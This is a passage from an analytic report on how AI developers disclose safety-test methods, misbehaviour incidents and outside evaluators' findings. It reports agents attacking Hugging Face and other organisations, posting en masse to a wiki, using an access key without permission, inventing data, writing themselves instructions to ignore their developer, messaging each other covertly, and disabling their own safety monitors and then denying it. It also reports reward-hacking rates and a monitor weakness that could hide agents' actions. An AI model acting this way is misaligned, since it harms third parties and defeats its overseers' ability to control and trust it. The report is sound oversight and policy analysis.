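The bound assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might reach 300 trials by asking 30 questions ten times each. If the model always responds to a given question in the same way, there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 9.5% instead of 1%.

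It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Say a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, all of them single questions. In real use, 10% of harmful requests come at the end of long conversations, and the model complies with 20% of those. Even if it never fails on single questions, its overall failure rate is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. That is twice the bound, which was correct only for single questions. Once attackers learn that long conversations work better, they will use them more often, and the overall rate will rise towards 20%.

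Anthropic itself has warned that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company also recommended that developers report statistical uncertainty and document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, dates Anthropic's paper to 13 November 2026 and notes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies.

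More trials don't help if a test measures the wrong thing. In one of Anthropic's older tests, models design DNA fragments that should assemble into a dangerous virus without alerting the companies that screen DNA orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of the ten viruses. Anthropic cautions that the grading can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not produce a working virus, and it plans to drop the test. Because Anthropic disclosed this problem, readers can tell that the nine failures are only weak evidence that the model can't design such fragments.

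### Why test conditions matter

A model's score on a test can vary widely with its harness, the software that passes the task to the model and carries out its actions. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in a hacking test with a standard harness that the testers use for every company's models, but 95% with a harness its developer designed to manage which information is available to the model during a long task.

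The first score is better for comparing the model with another company's, since both can use the same harness. The second shows what the model can do with software built for it. For a dangerous ability, the higher score usually matters more, because a determined attacker will also look for the best software. Publishing only the 60%, without describing the harness, could make the model look much less dangerous than it is.

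Smaller changes can reverse a ranking. Anthropic updated its version of a virology knowledge test so that newer models could use their full reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 in the old version, but Mythos 5 led 0.59 to 0.55 in the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. That is reasonable, since all the scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.221. But comparing one model's old score with the other's new score would give the wrong impression of which had improved.

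Developers should therefore give dates for their tests as well as their models. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations. On 22 September it added to the system card a note about the change and an appendix with Astra's results on the new versions, so readers can compare Astra with later models on the same tests.

### How much developers disclose about their tests

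Anthropic's card contains more about methods than many developers publish. In their 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues found that companies tested their flagship models extensively but often revealed too little about how for outsiders to reproduce the results. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release.

Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions and answers may do well from memory.

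Overlap between a model's training data and a test can make the model look more or less dangerous than it is. Training on the answers to a test of weapons knowledge would exaggerate the model's danger, while training it to refuse the same harmful requests that appear in a safety test would exaggerate its safety. Readers who don't know about the overlap can't tell which way to adjust the result.

The RNA and virus-shell tests in the Mythos 5.1 card largely avoid this problem because the sequences are unpublished, but that also means outsiders can't run those tests. Another organisation could solve both problems by keeping the questions secret and running the tests for several developers.

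Outsiders can also design their own tests for released models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, a start-up that says it funds its own public assessments, measured how often models exploit flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This approach works for behaviour that anyone with access to a model can observe. It can't answer the CB-2 question, because the public can use only the version of the model with the strictest safeguards.

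### Disclosures about models' reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can monitor this text for signs that a model plans to do something harmful. Monitoring fails if the text is unreadable or doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Davies and Bearman chose five indicators of how well chain-of-thought monitoring works and audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed about each by mid-October 2026.

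| Indicator | What it covers | Disclosure by all three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Whether vetted outsiders can read the full reasoning and check whether the model needs it for hard problems | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether people can follow the text | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitoring misses | Partial |
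| Uplift | How much better monitoring works with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone | Full |

None of the three developers fully covered all five indicators, but at least one developer reported on each indicator. Davies and Bearman conclude that developers could feasibly report all five. The table supports this most clearly for uplift, the only indicator that any developer disclosed in full. A partial mark typically means that the developer covered only one method or subject, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Companies may find it much harder to disclose the remaining information than to publish these partial results.

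Even full disclosure wouldn't make the companies' results comparable. All three reported uplift, but they used different tasks, conditions and measures. Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the choice of test to developers, partly because a company could tune its model to a prescribed one, but this makes results harder to compare. If each company ran a shared test as well as its own, readers would have at least one figure they could compare.

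Outsiders especially need access to the full reasoning, because they can't reproduce results on the other four indicators without it. Davies and Bearman note that current disclosures rely largely on developers' own evaluations. They recommend repeating the audit with deeper access, through either embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation.

### Which details are too dangerous to publish?

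Some of the evidence behind these conclusions would be dangerous to publish. Experts rated the catastrophic scenarios they developed with Mythos 5.1 as largely feasible, so publishing them would mean publishing attack plans. Publishing working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, or details of unfixed software flaws, would also be dangerous. Even a report that left out such details could alert attackers to something they hadn't considered.

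McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such material out of the public report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Parts of this arrangement already exist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their evaluations with such institutes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give outside evaluators access to material such as unreleased models, source code and evaluation data, as each assessment requires.

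Developers could also share a model's full reasoning with vetted reviewers. Davies and Bearman recommend limiting access to qualified outsiders because the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer, and because rivals could use it to train their own models.

Anthropic could safely publish the most useful figures missing from the CB-2 case. For example, it could report that reviewers found a serious error in 14 of 20 plans and that non-specialists had missed nine of those errors, without describing any of the plans.

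When a detailed record would reveal commercial secrets, a developer could publish a rough estimate instead. Rivals might learn something from a detailed record of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. But the company has already said that AI has not doubled its pace of progress, so it could probably say whether its best estimate of the speedup is above or below 1.5 times without revealing much more.

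A statement from a vetted reviewer helps only if readers know what the reviewer checked. For the Mythos 5.1 card, METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research, using benchmark scores and other information from Anthropic, an interview with an Anthropic staff member, and ten working days of access to the model. METR tentatively concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But it said its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. The card contains no outside assessment of Anthropic's overall conclusion on CB-2, although that conclusion depends heavily on expert judgement and on material too dangerous to publish.

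## How quickly and fully do developers report their own incidents?

In 2026 several AI models did things nobody had planned, and some broke into other organisations' systems. Outsiders usually depend on the developer to report what happened, because it holds most of the records. According to a Reuters story in Hindustan Times, OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months after they occurred, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

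When a developer reports an incident three months after it happened, the developer may have taken that long to notice it, or may have noticed it the same day and waited to publish. Better monitoring would shorten the first kind of delay but not the second.

### Four dates

To tell such cases apart, an outsider needs to know when the event happened, when the developer discovered it, when the people affected were notified, and when the public got a report.

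The time from event to discovery mostly depends on how closely the developer watches its models. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that a run of incidents was partly due to its having lacked the security controls to catch them. But a long delay can also be a sign of diligence, because a developer that searches a year of old records will find old incidents it would otherwise have missed.

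The next gap, between discovering an incident and telling the people affected, matters most to those people. Until they know, they can't change their passwords, check what they have lost or warn their own users. A developer may need some days to work out whose system its model reached, but it has few other good reasons to wait.

The time from discovery to the public report shows how long the developer kept an incident from the public, but not why. The developer may have had a good reason to wait, such as a security flaw that the victim had not yet fixed.

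Discovery is the hardest of the four dates to establish. It could mean the first automatic alert, an engineer's suspicion or the end of an investigation. A developer that counts from the end of the investigation will appear to report faster without publishing any sooner. The victim can confirm when it was notified, and anyone can look up when a report was published, but usually only the developer knows when its staff discovered the incident.

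### The 2026 cases

| Case | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to those affected | Public report | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | The victim |
| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Not established | 10 September | Not established | Not established |
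| Anthropic's three breaches during evaluations | From April | Not established | Not established | 30 July | The developer |
| OpenAI agents' posts on a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before the public report, according to Reuters | Not established | 4 September | Researchers |
| OpenAI agents' interference with safety monitoring | 3 and 6 October | Not established | No outside party affected | 20 October | The developer |

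"Not established" doesn't mean that the developer failed to act.

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were the likely attackers to 20 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then. KSL gives 21 July as the date of OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI took about a week to find out and one day to tell the public. (Outside evaluators later investigated the incident as well.)

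OpenAI therefore did badly on detection and well on publication, a difference that reporting only a single lag of eight days would hide. The quick announcement is only modest evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. OpenAI could not have kept it secret, and staying silent would have risked someone else tracing it to the company.

The Medicare case is harder to judge because OpenAI has not published the date it discovered the access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the government 84 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI may have discovered the access only the day before it gave notice, or it may have known for nearly twelve weeks while the government had no reason to check the portal.

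Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the first of these evaluations and nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic may have known about the breaches for months, or OpenAI's incident may have prompted it to search its records.

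The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents "months after the fact". Because that delay is counted from the incident itself, readers can't tell for any of the three companies how much of it came from slow detection and how much from a decision to wait.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not report

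The DSEwiki case provides better evidence of a decision to wait. DSEwiki is a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents there and published a report on Friday 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

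Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the activity and chosen not to make it public. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

The second reason makes some sense if reports are meant to inform researchers, who learn less from a second example of a known problem. It is much weaker for whoever runs the wiki, since OpenAI's earlier reports were about other people's systems. Outsiders also need repeated cases to judge whether a problem is getting worse. If a developer reports only the first example of each kind, the public record will look the same whether the behaviour happened once or a hundred times.

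OpenAI denied claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and complained that Reuters and the researchers would not let it see their findings before publication. Gizmodo noted that Reuters had also relied on two anonymous people, who said OpenAI had learned of the incident weeks earlier. If they are right, this gives a rough discovery date, which OpenAI had not published.

CNA reports that OpenAI also acknowledged some incidents besides the wiki, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public.

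### OpenAI's framework of 16 September

After the wiki report, OpenAI promised to set rules for such disclosures. It published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six incidents. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to deployment. An incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI doesn't have to publish every odd output, but the wiki posts would probably qualify now, because falling short of a security incident is no longer enough reason to leave them out.

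Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams then look into what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leadership, but nobody outside OpenAI has a say.

The deadline depends on which of three tracks the teams choose. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes them as follows:

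- **Ready for disclosure:** cases that need little more investigation, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
- **Minor investigation:** cases that need more technical review, which it aims to publish within 12 business days
- **Larger investigation:** complex cases, which may require notice to third parties or a broader safety review, with no fixed timetable

OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the third track, according to CNA. The company's most serious incident of the year would therefore have had no reporting deadline under the new rules, while an incident in which a model uploaded a harmless file would have had a deadline of six or 12 days. Incidents that affect a third party generally go on the third track, even though someone outside the company urgently needs the information. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating,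 but it hasn't promised to.

OpenAI could set a deadline for the initial notice alone, since complex cases take longer to investigate. For example, it could commit to confirming within six business days that an incident has occurred and giving the date of the next update.

Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI "will" publish within the two deadlines, while Gulf News reports that it "aims to". A report on the 13th business day would break a promise only under the first wording. News accounts also give the number of days but not when OpenAI starts counting. If the count starts when the teams assign a case to a track, the deadlines don't include the time they take to review it beforehand.

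Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) before the framework came out that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". He would prefer laws that cover these events. OpenAI presents the framework as a first step towards industry-wide standards, and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

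### The six incidents

None of the six reports published with the framework concerned anything as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered several of the incidents, so readers can calculate the delay before publication.

| What the model did | Discovered | Days until the report of 16 September |
|---|---|---|
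| An unreleased model in the GPT-6 Astra family wrote instructions into its own task summaries, some telling it to ignore its developer | 9 August | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data | 9 July | 69 |
| A model used an access key without permission, then made up the earnings figures it could not find | 25 May | 114 |
| A model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | 25 May | 114 |
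| Models in separate training runs used an internal software repository to exchange messages | Not established | Not established |
| Agents shared a workbook through public websites, despite instructions to use only local files | Not established | Not established |

The shortest of these delays, 38 days, is more than twice the 12 business days that OpenAI now allows for a minor investigation. These cases predate the framework, so they don't breach it, but OpenAI will have to be much faster to comply with it.

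The file upload shows why the discovery date matters. OpenAI says it observed all six cases in the previous six months, but the earliest happened in October 2025, eleven months before the report. The Indian Express' account of that October case closely matches the upload in the table. If they are the same incident, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and nearly four more to publish it. The new deadlines could shorten only the second delay.

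OpenAI has been fairly frank about its reporting delays. It described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and said it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or include them in the system card for a new model. This is convenient for the developer and tidier for readers, but it delays disclosure of the earlier cases in each batch.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra before reporting the incident. It discovered the behaviour on 9 August, began the release on 3 September, and published the report 13 days later. OpenAI says the released version did not do the same thing. That may be right, but it would have been useful for customers to read that claim and the evidence for it on launch day.

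OpenAI said the six reports were an initial set that did not include every case it knew about or reflect the full range or severity of incidents the framework covers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, each report should include what happened, any harm it caused and how OpenAI discovered it. An outsider can therefore learn a fair amount about each published case, but can't tell how many cases are unpublished.

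### A disclosure made under the new rules

OpenAI reported on 20 October that two agents had interfered with its safety monitoring during internal coding work. A GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off alerts meant for the security team on 3 October, and a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor on 6 October and then denied doing so, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

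The report appeared 17 days after the first event and 14 days after the second, or 12 and ten business days excluding a public holiday. Both cases therefore met the deadline for a minor investigation, even if OpenAI discovered each event on the day it happened and started counting that day. On that count, they would have missed the six-day deadline. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) adds that the incident affected nobody outside the company, so it had no obvious reason to go on the slow track.

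OpenAI also published before it understood the cause. It said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation" and was still considering whether the models had followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid monitoring. This is what the framework promised, and it is a clear improvement on waiting 38 to 114 days. But this is only one report about an internal matter. OpenAI mentioned several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off but gave no dates, so outsiders can't work out how long those took to become public. The harder test will be an incident that harms another organisation and that only OpenAI knows about.

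### Other developers

OpenAI says the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. Individual companies may still have their own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on how the company detects, investigates and externally reports critical safety incidents.

If Anthropic disclosed an incident only in its regular Risk Reports, the public could wait up to half a year, compared with 12 business days for a similar case on OpenAI's middle track. But Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the next report, and it announced its three breaches in July outside those reports. In the week OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic also disclosed how much of its research its models now lead.

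### Reasons to wait

Early reports can be wrong. A developer might announce that its agent broke into a company, then find out a week later that a person had done it with a stolen account. The correction would probably get less attention than the announcement. Investigators may also need time to determine which systems the agent reached, and legal obligations can limit what the developer can publish.

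The security of victims is a stronger reason. If a hospital's system still has the flaw that an agent used, a public report could help other attackers find it. The developer should leave out the details, and perhaps the hospital's name, until the hospital has fixed the flaw. But the same risk is a reason to tell the hospital sooner, because it can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. A developer that cites victims' security to explain a late public report should be able to show that it told the victims early.

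Uncertainty about the cause is the weakest of these reasons, because a developer can report what it knows and correct it later. OpenAI, for example, published its October report without explaining the cause.

Waiting also leaves other developers unwarned, and they may be running similar tests with similar weaknesses. OpenAI argues that published examples can reveal weak safeguards and help others look for the same problems. The evaluations in which Anthropic's models breached three organisations dated back to April, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. An early warning from Anthropic might have led OpenAI to check its own tests, but Anthropic could have given one only if it had noticed the breaches before OpenAI's evaluation.

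As with safety reports, these reasons mostly justify withholding particular details, not keeping quiet about the incident itself.

### Why the most open developer can look the worst

Suppose two developers each run a million agent tasks in a year and publish every incident they find. The first monitors 900,000 tasks and finds 90 incidents. The second monitors 50,000 and finds 20. Newspapers would report more incidents at the first company, even though it found only one in every 10,000 monitored tasks, while the second found one in every 2,500. If the monitored tasks were typical and both companies' monitors worked equally well, the second company's agents misbehaved four times as often.

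A third developer that monitored nothing would have no incidents to report, unless a victim or a researcher found one.

The same bias affects the reporting lag. When a developer searches its old records, it finds incidents that happened months ago, and its average time from event to report goes up. Critics who compare developers by that average would reward those that never search. The times from discovery to notice and to publication are fairer measures, as long as developers report discovery dates honestly.

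After California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 known incidents, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. OpenAI has a point when it objects to being singled out, because the number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard OpenAI and others have looked for them. But the objection doesn't excuse the wiki case, in which OpenAI is accused of knowing about the problem and saying nothing.

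Developers could make the comparison fairer by publishing how much they monitor. Anthropic has released some of this information. According to Scripps News, it runs about 30,000 agents internally at any time and devotes 6% to 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. Readers would also need to know what share of the agents' work is monitored and how many incidents the monitoring found. OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs. It could also report how many cases employees flagged, how many of those it decided not to publish, and how many tasks it checked to find them.

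## Can outside evaluators see enough and publish what they find?

OpenAI decides which of its incidents to disclose, and Anthropic decides whether its models are below CB-2. An outside evaluator that saw the same evidence could publicly disagree with them. But the developer usually decides whether the evaluator gets access, what it may examine and how much of the evidence it can publish.

Even a careful evaluator can rely on what the developer tells it. In November 2025 METR, the non-profit that later assessed Mythos 5.1, concluded that further development after OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held. It based this conclusion on its own tests, the model's written reasoning, and "assertions shared by OpenAI" about topics such as training. METR disclosed its reliance on those assertions, so readers who don't trust OpenAI can discount the part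 of the argument that depends on them.

### What an outside report depends on

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick one that is inexperienced or easy to please. It also has few evaluators to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* puts the whole field at a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

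An evaluator's findings apply only to the questions it was free to ask. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR said it had not assessed Opus 5.5's alignment.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its assessment and then got only four days, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

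An evaluator may also depend on the developer for money or something equally valuable. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products. It has disclosed that this encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies", that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR can afford to refuse fees because donors committed about $71 million to it in six months (CNBC, 2026). A smaller evaluator might have to take a developer's money or close down.

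Letting developers edit an evaluator's reports can make a good evaluation useless to the public. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a serious flaw, and an evaluator finds it in 16 of them and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator publishes freely, 84 models get a clean report, and four of those, about 5%, have the flaw. If the developers delete the finding from the other 16 reports, all 100 models get a clean report and 20% of them have the flaw, the same share readers would have estimated without any evaluation.

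Redaction does less damage if it removes only the details that would help an attacker or a rival. Suppose an evaluator finds that an agent escaped a safety monitor in 30 of 100 attempts by using a particular trick. The developer has a good reason to withhold the description of the trick until it has fixed the flaw. But if it also removes the "30", readers can't learn how often the agent escaped, which is the main finding.

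Finally, people who report bad news need protection from retaliation. A developer could refuse to work with an evaluator again, or punish employees for helping the evaluator too much.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine its internal records. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC. The investigation is the best-documented example of how these conditions affect a report, because the researchers described many of the difficulties themselves.

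The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reports that the work took six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have had to write their report from the less complete set. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit and supplying the transcripts, but the public benefited only because the researchers noticed the gaps, which are hard to spot in a company's records on a first visit.

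The team was also small. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), it consisted of two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit. Three people on site for six days could do at most 18 person-days of work there. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

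Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, calls the research "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, but an incomplete study can still establish a lot. If the researchers read a transcript in which agents planned an attack, that transcript is still evidence of the planning, even if the automated analysis made errors elsewhere. Relying on AI agents for the analysis is a bigger problem for claims about how common something was, or that it never happened, because those depend on the agents having read everything properly.

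OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said they also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. Changes in emphasis can matter because far fewer people will read a finding on page 40 than one in the opening summary. Outsiders would need to see the earlier draft to tell whether the edits made a change like that.

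The researchers also disclosed their worry that a developer might be deterred from bringing in outside evaluators after a serious incident. They said this risk shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

Their worry was reasonable even from the public's point of view. Suppose developers would invite evaluators to investigate two of the next ten serious incidents after a blunt report, but six after a tactful one. An evaluator who cared only about informing the public might choose tact. This could happen without any threat from OpenAI, and even if the evaluator refused its money. Evaluators would no longer have this reason for tact if developers had to let investigators in, for example by law. Until then, evaluators could publish a list of the changes they made at the developer's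 request, leaving out confidential details.

### Stricter and looser terms in the same year

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises". They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

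METR and Redwood had good access, but the public learned little from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the groups could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

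There are good reasons not to publish 61 pages on how to evade a monitor. Hiding the fact that OpenAI redacted the summary is harder to justify, because a note such as "OpenAI removed two findings here" would not help an attacker.

An exercise earlier in the year had better terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one. The companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report but "had no editorial control" (METR, 2026). METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

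Before anyone made new promises in September, all four companies had accepted an arrangement that let them protect their secrets and left METR in control of its conclusions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

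Neither the phrase about access nor the one about publication has an agreed definition. Mother Jones reports that METR later described the ideal for experiments on unreleased models: evaluators could use roughly the same code and infrastructure as the company's own researchers on the same subject, down to its simulation tools and the code it trains models with. An evaluator who can only send questions to the finished model can't investigate a suspicion that a training run rewarded deception the way an employee could, by looking at the code, running an experiment and asking the person who designed the run.

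OpenAI gave more detail on 22 September. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether the team followed the safety case's conditions. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

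The same month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, they ask for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reports that they also argue an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

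The letter and the companies' promises agree on many points. They differ most on who settles disputes over what is confidential, and on what happens to an evaluator the company does not want to work with again.

### The negotiations over publication

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account relies mainly on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. But one person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

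The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets without limiting what the report could say, though employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. But some trade secrets are also evidence of risk. For example, a company may regard a training method as a trade secret when the evaluator's main finding is that the method rewards a model for hiding its mistakes.

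Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship.

This is a partial denial. A right to approve a report is editorial control, so Anthropic's terms for new firms conflict with what Amodei promised unless a firm can publish its key findings even when Anthropic rejects the full report. A new evaluator will probably make more factual mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those by commenting on a draft. METR's summary on Opus 5.5 worked roughly this way, since Anthropic could review and edit it but METR approved the final text.

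OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. METR and Redwood were not free to disclose this in the summer pilot, so OpenAI has not always followed the practice it called standard.

What evaluators can publish also depends heavily on how their contracts define "confidential". Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but if the definition covers everything an evaluator learns on site, the company can block nearly any finding without claiming a right to approve the report.

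### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that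 he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter, the three fired researchers urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what they had mentioned in their letter. The company said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It also agreed with the three that being able to monitor frontier models is important. Associated Press' *OpenAI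 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reasons for the dismissals.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. The employees may have shared something they had agreed to protect, perhaps without realising it, or OpenAI may have used a rule about information to remove critics. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, and publishing accusations against named people could be unfair to them. Those are weaker reasons for not giving the three themselves a written explanation, which Balesni had publicly requested.

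The dismissals could harm outside evaluation even if OpenAI was entirely justified. If METR asks an OpenAI engineer why a monitor failed, she may know that a colleague was fired after talking to METR, but not what he said wrong. Her safest course is then to say very little. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing rules on what employees may discuss with evaluators and whom to ask if unsure.

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the assessors it announced the following month, but on narrow terms.

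### Anthropic and Accenture

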